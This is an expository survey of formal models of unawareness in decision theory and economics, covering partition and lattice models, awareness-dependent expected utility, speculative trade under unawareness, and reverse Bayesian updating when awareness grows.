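The model avoids the 1998 impossibility theorem because the agent does not know the whole state space S, which includes snow. Ewerhart shows that plausibility, KU introspection and AU reflection all hold if the state space is rich enough. But according to Schipper, the model violates weak necessitation, which requires anyone who is aware of any event to know S. This looks like a serious fault in the standard model, where it suggests that the agent is aware of rain but does not know that it is raining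 or not raining. The violation can be read more mildly when states are missing, because the truism she accepts is "rain or sun", and S is a larger event that she has not thought of. The model has no separate event for "raining or not raining" as she understands it, so it cannot represent her knowledge of it.

The 1994 definition of awareness also fails in this model, unless the agent is aware of everything. Suppose she knows that it is raining exactly when it rains. Then the event that she does not know that it is raining is "sun or snow", which she cannot think of. So on a sunny day she neither knows that it is raining nor knows that she does not know it. The 1994 definition would therefore count her as unaware of rain, although rain is on her list.

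Heifetz and colleagues object that in Ewerhart's model a person who is unaware of an event believes its negation. They allow that this may suit some view of unawareness but consider it incompatible with the other formal approaches, including their own. The objection is strong if unawareness means lacking a concept. Someone without the concept of snow does not believe that there is no snow, but she does believe that it is raining or sunny, and she would accept a bet on it at any odds. A model with a single set of states represents "there is no snow" and "it is raining or sunny" as the same event, so in the model she holds both beliefs.

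Aumann's result on agreement can hold even when agents are certain of something false. Ewerhart finds that agents whose information may be delusive still cannot commonly believe that their updated probabilities differ. In Galanis's variant of the lattice, however, Watson and Holmes could hold different probabilities because Watson was wrong about what Holmes knew.

### Questions as partitions

In *Modeling Unawareness in Arbitrary State Spaces*, Li asks what remains of the product model if the state space is an arbitrary set. In her example, Alice has spent her life in Montana and is planning a trip to Florida, where the weather can be sun, rain without a hurricane, or a hurricane. Alice has never thought of hurricanes.

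In this model, a question is a partition of the state space, and each block is an answer. "Is it sunny?" has the blocks {sun} and {rain, hurricane}, and "Is there a hurricane?" has the blocks {hurricane} and {sun, rain}. An agent's subjective states are the blocks she gets by combining the answers to all the questions she has in mind. Alice has only the first question in mind, so her subjective states are {sun} and {rain, hurricane}.

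She can think only of events that do not cut through a block. In probability theory, such an event is called measurable with respect to the partition, and Li describes unawareness as a measurability constraint, a limit on which events the agent can tell apart. If W(s) is the agent's partition at state s and P(s) is the set of states that her information leaves open, then

U(E) = {s : E is not a union of blocks of W(s)}

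K(E) = {s : E is a union of blocks of W(s), and P(s) ⊆ E}.

Of the eight events in the example, Alice is aware of four: the empty event, "sun", "rain or hurricane", and the whole space. She is unaware of "hurricane" and "rain without a hurricane" because she lacks the question that distinguishes ordinary rain from a hurricane. If her information is {rain}, she can conclude only {rain, hurricane}. Symmetry holds because the complement of a union of blocks is also a union of blocks. Her explicit knowledge is what she would know with full awareness, except for knowledge of events that contain only part of a block.

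Li claims that this partition model is essentially equivalent to the product model. A product model is easy to convert into a partition model, because each question divides the combinations of answers into blocks. To convert a partition model into a product model, one picks a minimal set of questions that together separate every pair of states, and replaces each state with its list of answers.

| State | Sunny? | Hurricane? |
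|---|---|---|
| Sun | yes | no |
| Rain | no | no |
| Hurricane | no | yes |
| none | yes | yes |

Three states occupy three of the four combinations, and the fourth is impossible. If we allow impossible combinations, we can write any measurability constraint on a single agent as a missing dimension.

Li extends the result to what several agents know about one another, but only on the condition that what an agent learns about the answer to one question does not depend on the answers to others. Without this condition, one agent may be unaware that another's information about a shared question can vary. The product model handles such cases with a rule that uses the actual answers to the missing questions, which an arbitrary state space does not supply.

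The other limit of the partition model is that it treats Charlie's truisms about rain and about hearing as the same event, since both are the whole space. His example therefore has 16 events in the partition model, and he is aware of four of them, whereas in the product model it has 26 and he is aware of six. Li acknowledges the difference and explains that being aware of an event in the partition model means being aware of it under at least one description.

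Alice never knows that there is a hurricane, so the event "Alice does not know that there is a hurricane" holds at all three states and is the whole space. She knows this event, because the whole space is always a union of blocks. So she is unaware of the hurricane but knows that she does not know about it, which violates the plausibility condition in the impossibility theorem. On Li's interpretation this is harmless, because all she knows here is that it is sunny or not sunny. But the equivalence preserves only which facts an agent knows, not how she would describe them.

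### Aware of the question, unaware of an answer

The partition {sun}, {rain, hurricane} is the analyst's description of Alice. Alice would say that it will be sunny or it will rain. She asks about the weather in Florida but lacks only one possible answer, a hurricane. Li calls this partial unawareness. More generally, the term covers any case in which the answers to questions the agent is unaware of are correlated with the answers to questions she is aware of.

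To describe partial unawareness from the agent's side, Li replaces each block with the state the agent has in mind and calls the result the interpolation model. Alice's space becomes {sun, rain}, a subset of the full space, which closely resembles Ewerhart's starting point. W°(s) is now the set of states the agent has in mind, and she considers possible those that are compatible with her information, P°(s) ∩ W°(s).

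Negation then has two meanings. The complement of "sun" is "rain" on Alice's list and "rain or hurricane" on the full list. If a friend who knows about hurricanes tells her that it will not be sunny, she hears that it will rain, and neither of them notices the misunderstanding. Li therefore defines two knowledge operators for events E that lie within the agent's list:

- positive knowledge, K⁺(E): every state she considers possible is in E;
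- negative knowledge, K⁻(E): every state she considers possible is on her list but outside E.

In the standard model, knowing E is the same as knowing that its complement is false. Here, the first can be mistaken when the second is correct. Suppose the agent's information never rules out the true state. If the true state is on her list, it is among the states she considers possible, so whatever she knows is true. If it is missing, it cannot belong to any event drawn from her list. She is then wrong about every event she knows to be true, but still right about every event she knows to be false.

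Suppose Alice can tell whether it is sunny, and a hurricane arrives. She knows that it is not sunny, and from this she infers, and takes herself to know, that it is raining in the ordinary way. She is wrong, though the inference would be valid if her list of states were complete. If she is deciding whether to drive along the coast, she will act on this false conclusion.

Li's other example is a game in which Alice has three actions, a₁, a₂ and A, and Bob has never thought of A. He can observe only whether she plays a₂. When she plays A, he sees that she has not played a₂ and wrongly concludes that she has played a₁.

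The interpolation model requires P°(s) ∩ W°(s) to contain at least one state. Without this condition, information could eliminate every state on the agent's list. For example, a person who has only "rain" and "sun" in mind may look out of the window and see snow. Li excludes such cases because the person would then have to consider "none of the above", and so would be aware of it. That is a reasonable account of what the person would do next, but it gives her a state she did not have before she looked. This problem never arises for an agent who lacks only a dimension, because some state on her list always fits what she sees.

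### One lawsuit, described in two ways

In the firm example, the same gap can be a missing state or a missing dimension, depending on what the modeller puts into a state. In the lattice, the buyer lacks the lawsuit dimension, and one of her two states is always correct.

In Karni and Vierø's construction, a state specifies the consequence of each of her acts. If the only act is buying a share, and the consequences are the possible values of what she gets, then she has two states when she has thought of only $100 and $120. The lawsuit could bring the value down to $80, which she has not thought of. If there is a lawsuit and no innovation, neither of her two states is correct. When she hears of the lawsuit, she gains a third state, and her awareness has grown by expansion.

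So an agent who lacks a dimension avoids error only on the questions she has asked. At s₂, where there is a lawsuit and no innovation, the buyer is right that there is no innovation but wrong that the share is worth $100. Her knowledge in the lattice is still true, because "the share is worth $100" is not an event based on her state "no innovation". If it were, it would have to hold at every more detailed version of that state, including s₂, where the share is worth $80.

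Supporters of missing dimensions can still argue that they explain more clearly what unawareness is. Schipper values models that separate unawareness from mistakes in processing information, and the interpolation model combines the two. Alice lacks a concept, and she also treats her list as complete. Someone can lack the concept of a hurricane without treating her list as complete, if she reads her state as "not sunny" and leaves open what else that might include. The lattice and the product model also describe what people know about each other's unawareness in more general settings than Li's partitions do.

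For predicting decisions, missing states have an advantage that redescription does not remove. When the patient hears of drug C, each of his old states splits, but drugs A and B have the same consequences in both halves, so everything he thought about those two drugs still applies. The consequence "worse" can also be treated as a refinement, by reading his old consequence "no change" as "no cure" and splitting it, but then the halves differ in exactly what he cares about. When he judged drug A worth trying, he was weighing a cure against no change, and he had never compared either with getting worse. Karni and Vierø make a similar criticism of a 2010 model by Ahn and Ergin, in which people overlook events and awareness grows by dividing the state space more finely. They argue that it can represent something like the discovery of a new act, but not the discovery of a new consequence.

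## Whether unawareness differs from assigning probability zero

One could object that a lattice is unnecessary, because a modeller could instead give the buyer all four of the analyst's states and have her assign probability zero to the two with a lawsuit. If she assigned probability 1/2 to each of the other two, she would value a share at $110 and pay nothing for protection against lawsuits, much like someone who has never thought of lawsuits. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who called it "folk wisdom" that unawareness is often just another name for a belief with probability zero, but who did not know whether this was right.

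### Probabilities on a lattice

In *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013) added probabilities to the lattice of state spaces. In game theory, a player's type is her state of mind, including her beliefs about other players' beliefs. In an unawareness type space, a player's type mapping t assigns to each state ω a probability measure t(ω) on one space of the lattice. That space represents what she is aware of, and the measure gives the probability she assigns to each state in that space.

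A measure μ on a richer space S′ also determines probabilities on any poorer space S. This derived measure is its marginal on S. For a set D of states in S,

μ|S(D) = μ({ω ∈ S′ : ω↓S ∈ D}).

The probability of a state in the poorer space is the total probability of the richer states that project to it. If each of the four full states has probability 1/4, "lawsuit" has a marginal probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in the lawsuit space.

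This does not work in the other direction. A measure on the innovation space determines the probability of an innovation but not of a lawsuit, so the buyer's probability of a lawsuit is undefined. The table compares the buyer with an investor who has thought of the lawsuit and is certain it will not happen.

| Event | Buyer, unaware of the lawsuit | Investor, certain of no lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
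| Innovation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No innovation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lawsuit | undefined | 0 |
| No lawsuit | undefined | 1 |

The operator Bᵖ(E) collects the states at which a person assigns E a probability of at least p:

Bᵖ(E) = {ω : t(ω)(E) ≥ p}.

Let B⁰(E) be the event that a person assigns E a probability of at least zero. This always holds in an ordinary model, where everyone assigns every event a probability. In an unawareness type space, B⁰(E) equals A(E), the event that she is aware of E, because she assigns E a probability, even zero, exactly when she is aware of it.

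The conditions on types resemble those on possibility sets, except that marginals replace projected possibility sets. These conditions imply probabilistic versions of plausibility, KU introspection, AU reflection and symmetry. For example, the buyer never assigns positive probability to being unaware of the lawsuit.

The referee could still reply that "undefined" and "zero" describe the same behaviour. To answer that, one has to find cases where an agent who is unaware of a state chooses differently from one who assigns it probability zero.

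### A test based on choices

Schipper starts from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 framework, in which an act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state, and a person's preferences between acts reveal her utilities and probabilities. Schipper defines acts on the states of every space in the lattice. For example, the act "buy a share" yields $80 at s₂ and $100 at "status quo", and the buyer's awareness determines which of these descriptions she considers.

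The decision maker has a separate preference relation for each space, because her ranking of acts can change when she becomes aware of something. In Schipper's example, a person likes onions more than any other food, but would rank them below some other vegetables if she were aware that an eminent expert suspects onions of causing a fatal disease.

Schipper applies the five standard Anscombe–Aumann conditions to each space separately and adds a sixth, which he calls confined extensionality. If two acts have the same outcomes at every state of the space S, a person who thinks in S is indifferent between them, even if they differ at states outside S. Preferences satisfy all six conditions exactly when each space S has a utility function u_S and a probability measure μ_S such that she prefers f to g if and only if

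Σ μ_S(ω) u_S(f(ω)) > Σ μ_S(ω) u_S(g(ω)),

where both sums run over the states ω of S, and u_S(f(ω)) is the expected utility of the lottery f(ω). Schipper calls this awareness-dependent subjective expected utility.

The test uses null events. Let f_E g be the act that has the outcomes of f on the event E and those of g everywhere else. E is null if she is indifferent between f_E g and h_E g for all acts f, g and h, so that what happens in E makes no difference to her choices. Schipper's formal definition covers only events she is aware of, and he puts "null" in quotation marks when he uses it in the wider sense needed here. He proves that:

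- she is unaware of E exactly when both E and its negation are null;
- she assigns probability zero to E exactly when E is null and its negation is not.

Ordinary zero probability cannot make both an event and its negation null, because their probabilities add up to 1. If both were null in a model with a single state space, the decision-maker would be indifferent between all acts, which one of the standard conditions excludes.

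Schipper illustrates the test with three contracts for the sale of the firm, which differ only in their clauses about the lawsuit. The table gives the buyer's payoff.

| Contract | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | If she does not think of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer is responsible for the lawsuit | $80 | $100 | $100 |
| 2. The seller is responsible | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 3. The seller is responsible, but the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit | $100 | $80 | $100 |

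Suppose a buyer who cares only about expected money assigns probability q to the lawsuit. Contracts 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 100 − 20q, 100 and 80 + 20q to her. She is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 only if q = 0, and between contracts 2 and 3 only if q = 1, so no value of q makes her indifferent among all three. If she is certain there will be no lawsuit (q = 0), she strictly prefers contract 2 to contract 3, whereas a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three.

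The objection therefore fails in its original form, because a buyer who assigns probability zero to the two lawsuit states would choose contract 2 over contract 3. But the unaware buyer behaves differently only if they can consider contracts that mention a lawsuit without noticing that they do. Schipper finds this plausible because such agreements can be many pages long.

### What impersonal expected utility concedes

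Someone who equates unawareness with zero probability can try again with a larger state space. Schipper merges all the spaces of the lattice into one "flattened" state space, which has nine states in the firm example. He extends a person's probability measure to this space by assigning zero to every state outside the space in which she thinks. The buyer therefore assigns probability 1/2 to each of "innovation" and "no innovation", and zero to the other seven states.

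The event that there is a lawsuit and its negation now both have probability zero. This is consistent because neither event contains either of the two states she has in mind.

Schipper calls this representation impersonal expected utility and proves that the same six conditions characterize it. Any pattern of choices that fits awareness-dependent expected utility therefore also fits a model with zero probabilities, so observing a person's choices cannot distinguish the two. This result gives the objection considerable support, since a modeller can use only ordinary probabilities without making worse predictions.

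But the modeller still needs the lattice to tell whether the agent is unaware of the lawsuit or has merely dismissed it. In the flattened space, the ordinary complement of the lawsuit event contains six states and has probability 1. To distinguish the two cases, the modeller must know that the event's negation is the smaller set {no lawsuit, s₃, s₄}, which only the lattice identifies. The conference version of Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* objects that this approach "overburdens" probability zero by using it for two different states of mind.

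Schipper's other criticism is that these probabilities cannot be the buyer's own. She cannot think "I assign probability zero to a lawsuit because I am unaware of it", since that thought would make her aware of it. Economists often treat people as if they reasoned with probabilities, and ordinarily people could, but nobody could reason with impersonal probabilities and remain unaware, because the 1998 impossibility theorem applies to the flattened space. This makes little difference to an analyst who only wants to predict one person's choices, but it matters in a game, where players must reason from beliefs they could actually hold.

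The answer also depends on how the modeller describes the acts. In a 2008 note that Schipper discusses, Li lets a person bet on the states she is aware of and then become aware of more. The modeller must decide how to describe each of her earlier bets once the new states are included. Under one of the rules Li considers, a person who is unaware of an event behaves as if she believed it would not happen.

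### Testing for unawareness without removing it

Confined extensionality implies that being offered an act never makes a person aware of anything new. Schipper admits that this can be unrealistic, since someone who reads all the fine print of an insurance contract may learn of risks she had not considered. He argues that Ahn and Ergin's 2010 model in effect assumes the opposite, that people always read the fine print.

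If an offer can change the buyer's awareness, an experimenter who makes one may remove the unawareness he is trying to measure, but he can still sometimes find evidence of it afterwards. Suppose she chooses f over g, then g over h, and then h over f. These choices form a cycle, which a fixed ranking cannot produce. They make sense if seeing h for the first time made her aware of something and changed her ranking to g, h, f. If the experimenter offers her f and g again, she should now choose g. The cycle indicates that she was unaware of something, though not of what, and it should not recur unless another offer makes her aware of something else.

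Testing the whole theory is even harder, because its conditions concern a person's preferences in every space of the lattice. An experimenter could test the choices of someone who has thought of neither the lawsuit nor the innovation, test her again after mentioning the lawsuit, and test her a third time after also mentioning the innovation. He would never observe her choices in the space containing only the innovation, because he would first have to make her unaware of the lawsuit. He could mention the innovation first to other people, but he would then have to assume that their preferences were comparable with hers.

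The null-event test also assumes that the buyer maximizes awareness-dependent expected utility. Without that assumption, she might be indifferent among the three contracts only because she found them too tedious to compare. Schipper would prefer a test that established both her unawareness and how she makes decisions.

### A trade that a common prior does not prevent

With several people, unawareness also affects speculative trade, which arises purely from differences in information or awareness. Economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that people's beliefs differ only because their information does. Common certainty is like common knowledge, except that people assign an event probability 1 instead of knowing it. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published a standard no-trade theorem in 1982. In models without unawareness, if people have a common prior and common certainty that both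 sides are willing to trade, then both sides are indifferent to trading.

Schipper shows that this fails in the firm example when each of the four full states has prior probability 1/4. Each state in the lawsuit space and in the innovation space then has marginal probability 1/2.

| Whose valuation | States considered | Expected value per share |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | lawsuit, no lawsuit | (80 + 100)/2 = $90 |
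| The buyer's | innovation, no innovation | (120 + 100)/2 = $110 |
| The buyer's, according to the owner | status quo | $100 |
| The owner's, according to the buyer | status quo | $100 |
| That of an analyst with both questions in mind | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | (100 + 80 + 120 + 100)/4 = $100 |

At $100 a share, the buyer and the owner each expect to gain $10, so each strictly prefers to trade. Each is certain that the other is indifferent. It is therefore common certainty that both are willing to trade. The analyst expects no gain for either side. For example, the buyer overpays by $20 at s₂ and gains $20 at the owner's expense at s₃.

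The result does not require probabilities. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2003) had already obtained it in *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* by assuming only that a person strictly prefers to buy if the value is at least the price in every state she considers possible and above it in at least one.

The owner and buyer can also trade when they have a question in common. In an example from *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007), both are unsure whether the firm's sales will be high, which makes it worth $100, or low, which makes it worth $80. As before, the lawsuit would lower the value by $20 and the innovation would raise it by $20. With equal probabilities throughout, the owner, who is unaware of the innovation, expects $80, and the buyer, who is unaware of the lawsuit, expects $100. Each thinks the other expects $90, so they trade at that price.

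Schipper points out that the word "prior" is misleading here, because there was never an earlier time when both parties had all four states in mind. Heifetz and colleagues instead derive the prior from people's beliefs. A person's prior on a space is a weighted average of her beliefs at the states of that space, and the priors on different spaces must be marginals of one another. For each event, the average covers only the states at which she is aware of the event, since at the others she does not assign it a probability at all.

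This makes the common prior a weaker requirement than it sounds. The owner's beliefs determine only the prior probability of the lawsuit, and the buyer's determine only that of the innovation. A prior of 1/2 on s₁ and 1/2 on s₄ would fit their beliefs just as well as a prior of 1/4 on each state, because neither person has an opinion about how the two events are related.

If we represent the same story with zero probabilities on the four full states, the owner and buyer no longer have a common prior. The owner would assign 1/2 to each of s₂ and s₄, and the buyer 1/2 to each of s₃ and s₄. The probability of an innovation would therefore be zero for the owner and 1/2 for the buyer. If they had these beliefs at every state, each would know the other's valuation, and both would know they were betting against each other.

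### The no-trade theorem and a $1 tax

Suppose the buyer must pay a tax of $1 on each share. She still expects a share to be worth $110, so she would gladly pay $101, including the tax. But the owner is certain that she values it at $100 and that she would refuse to pay $101. If she is willing to buy, she must strictly prefer to, and he cannot explain that preference with the states he has in mind.

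Changing the price does not help. The owner can make sense of the buyer's willingness to buy only at $99 or less, while the buyer can make sense of the owner's willingness to sell only at $100 or more. No price satisfies both conditions, so it can no longer be common certainty that both are willing to trade. In the zero-probability version, where each knows the other's valuation, the tax would only reduce the buyer's expected gain from $10 to $9.

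Heifetz and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. Suppose the lattice has finitely many states and the common prior is non-degenerate, meaning roughly that it gives every type a positive probability. Then, for any quantity v and any numbers x₁ < x₂, it cannot be common certainty that one person expects v to be at most x₁ and another expects it to be at least x₂. Two people with such a prior therefore cannot have common certainty that they both strictly prefer to trade. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extended the result to infinitely many states.

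The reason is that each step in a chain of beliefs about beliefs leads to the same space or a poorer one, so in a finite lattice the chain must eventually reach a space where everyone in it thinks in the same terms. The ordinary no-trade theorem applies there. In the firm example, this is the bare space, where the only value is $100 and a trade cannot benefit both sides.

Not every kind of mistaken belief has this property. Heifetz and colleagues compare unawareness with delusion in a single space of two equally likely states. In both states, one person considers only the first state possible and the other considers only the second. They share a prior but can still bet against each other, each openly certain of winning. Unaware people are also deluded in a sense, but only about matters they cannot express. The common prior still links their beliefs about everything they can both express.

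Heifetz and colleagues conclude that arbitrarily small transaction fees rule out speculative trade under unawareness. This is right if a trade requires common certainty that both sides are willing. But if the buyer just offered $100 a share and paid the tax, the owner would still value the share at $90 and might accept an offer he could not explain. The theorem implies he would have reason to be surprised, but it does not determine how he would respond.

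A similar theorem holds for agreement. Suppose people share a common prior, and it gives positive probability to the case where the probabilities they each assign to an event are common certainty. Then they all assign that event the same probability. The theorem applies only to events that they are all aware of, so in the firm example it doesn't restrict beliefs about the lawsuit or the innovation. In Galanis's variant of the lattice, by contrast, Holmes could act on a different probability from the one that was common knowledge.

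Schipper cites the no-trade theorem as evidence that some behaviour is ruled out even when people differ in what they are aware of. If nothing were ruled out, unawareness could never be tested. The theorem's prediction is hard to check in a market, though, because an observer sees who trades but not what is common certainty between them. A trade that takes place despite a tax could also mean that the traders had no common prior.

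Drawing conclusions from the absence of trade is no easier. In standard models, the converse of the no-trade theorem also holds, so people whose beliefs leave no room for speculative trade must have a common prior. This gives the common prior an economic meaning it otherwise lacks. Heifetz and colleagues found a counterexample to the converse under unawareness, so even an observer who could establish that no such trade was possible could not infer that people had a common prior.

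## How beliefs should change when awareness grows

If someone tells the buyer about the lawsuit, the two states she had in mind become four, and she needs probabilities for all of them. She cannot get them from conditioning, the usual rule for revising probabilities after new information.

Under conditioning, someone who learns A changes her probability for B to

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson divide Bayesian conditionalization into two parts. When an agent learns A, she becomes certain of A, and all her probabilities conditional on A stay the same. They call the second part rigidity. It makes the rule conservative, because she changes her beliefs only as far as learning A requires.

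Conditioning only removes states and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it cannot produce a probability for the lawsuit, to which the buyer had assigned none. Giving the lawsuit a prior probability of zero would not help, because conditioning would leave it at zero whatever else she learned. She has also learned only that there might be a lawsuit, which does not rule out any states.

### Keeping the old ratios

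Karni and Vierø propose that when awareness grows, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. They call this reverse Bayesianism. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.4 to rain and 0.6 to sun.

If she starts to distinguish light rain from heavy rain, her awareness grows by refinement. The probabilities of rain and sun must keep their ratio of 2 to 3, and rain and sun still cover every case, so the probability of rain stays at 0.4. She can divide it into 0.3 for light rain and 0.1 for heavy rain, or in any other way.

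If she hears of snow instead, her awareness grows by expansion. Suppose she gives snow a probability of 0.2. She must then split the remaining 0.8 between rain and sun in their old ratio, so rain gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and sun gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

In symbols, let π be her old probabilities and π* her new ones. For any two old states s and s′ with positive probability,

π*(s) / π*(s′) = π(s) / π(s′) under expansion,

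π*(E(s)) / π*(E(s′)) = π(s) / π(s′) under refinement,

where E(s) is the set of new states into which s splits.

The name fits expansion best, because expansion reverses conditioning. If she later learned that it would not snow, conditioning would divide 0.32 and 0.48 by 0.8 and return her to 0.4 and 0.6. Karni and Vierø also apply the rule when something a person had dismissed as impossible turns out to be possible, as when the doctors in Panama learned that their bowls of water could lead to yellow fever. Conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, but their rule gives the revived states some probability and scales down the probabilities of all the others by the same factor.

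Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine a person's prior either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a Bayesian chooses a prior once, while a reverse Bayesian has to make a new judgement at every discovery.

For refinement, the rule amounts to the lattice's condition that probabilities on a poorer space must be marginals of those on a richer one. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguishes theorists who treat it as a rule for updating over time from those who treat it as a consistency condition. The second use lets theorists vary what people are aware of without also varying their information.

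### The axioms behind the rule

Economists want some part of a person's preferences to stay the same after a discovery, because otherwise they could predict nothing about her behaviour afterwards. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, quote Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that in consumer theory, even a complete map of someone's preferences among existing goods provides no information about her preferences once a new good appears.

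In their original model, Karni and Vierø assume that a person's preferences satisfy the five standard Anscombe–Aumann axioms at each level of awareness, so she always maximizes expected utility. Three further axioms connect her preferences before and after a discovery.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Invariant risk preferences | She ranks lotteries with known odds over familiar consequences as she did before |
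| Awareness consistency, for expansion | If two acts have the same result as each other in every new state, she ranks them as she ranked their old versions |
| Projection consistency, for refinement | She ranks bets on the events that old states have become as she ranked the same bets on the old states |

If risk preferences are invariant, for example, someone who prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing still prefers the $40 after she becomes aware of snow.

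A pair of bets shows how awareness consistency fixes the ratios. Suppose she cares only about expected money. Before she hears of snow, she is indifferent between $60 if it rains and $40 if it is sunny, since each bet is worth $24 to her. Afterwards, both bets pay nothing if it snows. Because they pay the same in the new state, awareness consistency requires her to stay indifferent, so 60 × P(rain) = 40 × P(sun). The probabilities of rain and sun are still in the ratio 2 to 3, and at 0.32 and 0.48 each bet is worth $19.20. The general proof works the same way. The terms for the new states cancel, and because her utilities for the old consequences have not changed, her ranking of bets can stay the same only if the relative probabilities do too.

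For expansion, the axiom about known risks follows from the others, a result that Karni, Vierø and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) credit to Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018). Suppose a person prefers lottery p to lottery q before she hears of snow. By awareness consistency, she must afterwards prefer "p unless it snows" to "q unless it snows", provided that both pay the same in snow. Under the standard monotonicity condition, she can have that preference only if she still prefers p to q. So a theorist cannot keep awareness consistency and let attitudes to known risks change, and evidence of such a change would count against the whole theory.

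In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø drop the assumption of expected utility because experiments have found many systematic departures from it. A person still uses her probabilities to turn each act into a lottery, but she may rank lotteries in ways that violate expected utility. The consistency axiom now covers only comparisons between a bet on one old state and a lottery that offers the same prizes at known odds, yet the ratios between the old states' probabilities still stay the same as awareness grows.

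### Testing whether attitudes to risk change

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested the assumption about known risks in the laboratory. Participants chose repeatedly between a lottery and various sure amounts, in three phases. The first and third phases were the same for everyone, so the experimenters could look for effects of the second, which came in five versions. In the control version, participants faced an ordinary lottery. In another, they knew how many outcomes the lottery had and knew that they were unaware of some of them.

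According to Schipper, the data gave no reason to reject the assumption that risk preferences stay the same. He adds that participants became aware only of additional lottery outcomes, not of anything that might transform what a person wants. The support is also limited because a test that is too weak to detect the effect can fail to reject a false assumption.

*Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (2015) reports an experiment that did find an effect. Participants who had very imperfect knowledge of the possible states in the first part of the session later chose high-variance lotteries less often than other participants did. Their caution may come from having experienced uncertainty rather than from growth in awareness itself. But in most real discoveries, people also learn that their picture of the world was incomplete, so the two effects would be hard to separate outside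 a laboratory.

### The other tenant and the other tails

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley extended reverse Bayesianism from states to every proposition a person has in mind. As Mahtani presents his reasoning in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), a person who finds her categories too coarse has no reason to change her opinion about those categories. And if a new possibility is incompatible with the old ones, she should give it some probability while keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Someone who thought cold rain four times as likely as cold snow should still think so after she thinks of mist.

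Mahtani tests this with two stories. In the first, a guest is staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so "the singer is a tenant" also has probability 0.5. The guest then realises there may be another tenant.

In the second story, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he assigns probability 0.5 each to heads, tails and the lion. Then he becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

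If all the old ratios must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability zero. Stonehenge gets probability zero for the same reason. Limiting the rule to incompatible propositions does not solve the problem. "The landlord" is incompatible with both "Bob" and "a tenant", so it would have to remain as probable as each of them, which would again make "Bob" and "a tenant" equally probable.

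Suppose the new possibility deserves a probability of 0.2 in each story. The table gives the natural answers.

| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both stories | 0.5 | 0.5 | not conceived |
| Afterwards, for the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Afterwards, for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The guest has no new reason to favour the landlord over Bob, so he takes equal amounts of probability from both. The onlooker still believes that the coin is fair, so he takes all the probability from the lion. But before the discovery, the two men assigned the same probabilities to propositions with the same logical relations. A rule that uses only those probabilities and relations must therefore give the wrong result for one of the stories.

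One reply is that when the guest becomes aware of the other tenant, he first gives that possibility probability zero, as the rule requires, and then raises the probability. Mahtani answers that the second step cannot be conditioning, since conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson add that it would be odd for him to learn something with nothing to prompt it.

Another reply is that "the singer is a tenant" expresses a different proposition once the guest has thought of a second tenant, so the rule does not apply to it. But if every discovery replaced the old propositions with new ones, there would be no old ratios left to preserve.

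### Refinement or expansion?

Karni and Vierø's own version of the rule avoids the contradiction because it applies only to states, which exclude one another. But the modeller must decide what the states are. If the guest's states are "landlord" and "Bob", the other tenant is a new state, and the rule for expansion gives the natural answer. If the onlooker's states are "heads" and "tails", Stonehenge splits an old state, and the rule for refinement gives the natural answer. Both answers would be wrong if the modeller instead described the other tenant as splitting an old state and Stonehenge as a new one.

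Discovering snow creates the same ambiguity, because snow can be split off from either old state. If snow has probability 0.2 in every case, the results are as follows.

| How the modeller describes the discovery | Rain | Sun | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is added to rain and sun | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| "Not rain" splits into sun and snow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Not sun" splits into rain and snow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

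The choice of description can affect what people buy. Suppose the buyer gives equal probability to an innovation and to none, and then hears of the lawsuit. In the lattice this is a refinement, and if she gives each of the four full states probability 1/4, a share is worth $100 to her. In Karni and Vierø's construction, the lawsuit adds a third state, $80, to her old states of $100 and $120. If she gives $80 the same probability as in the lattice, 1/4, then $100 and $120 must stay equal at 3/8 each, and a share is worth $102.50. At a price of $101, she would buy only under Karni and Vierø's construction. Here refinement is clearly better, because a lawsuit would also reduce some of her $120 cases to $100.

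The basis of the old probabilities seems to decide such cases. The onlooker's 0.5 was based on the fairness of the coin, which concerns its sides and not its pictures. The guest's was based on having no reason to favour either of two people. A modeller who knows this can choose the right description, but a set of states and their probabilities doesn't include the reasons for those probabilities, so the rule needs information from outside the model.

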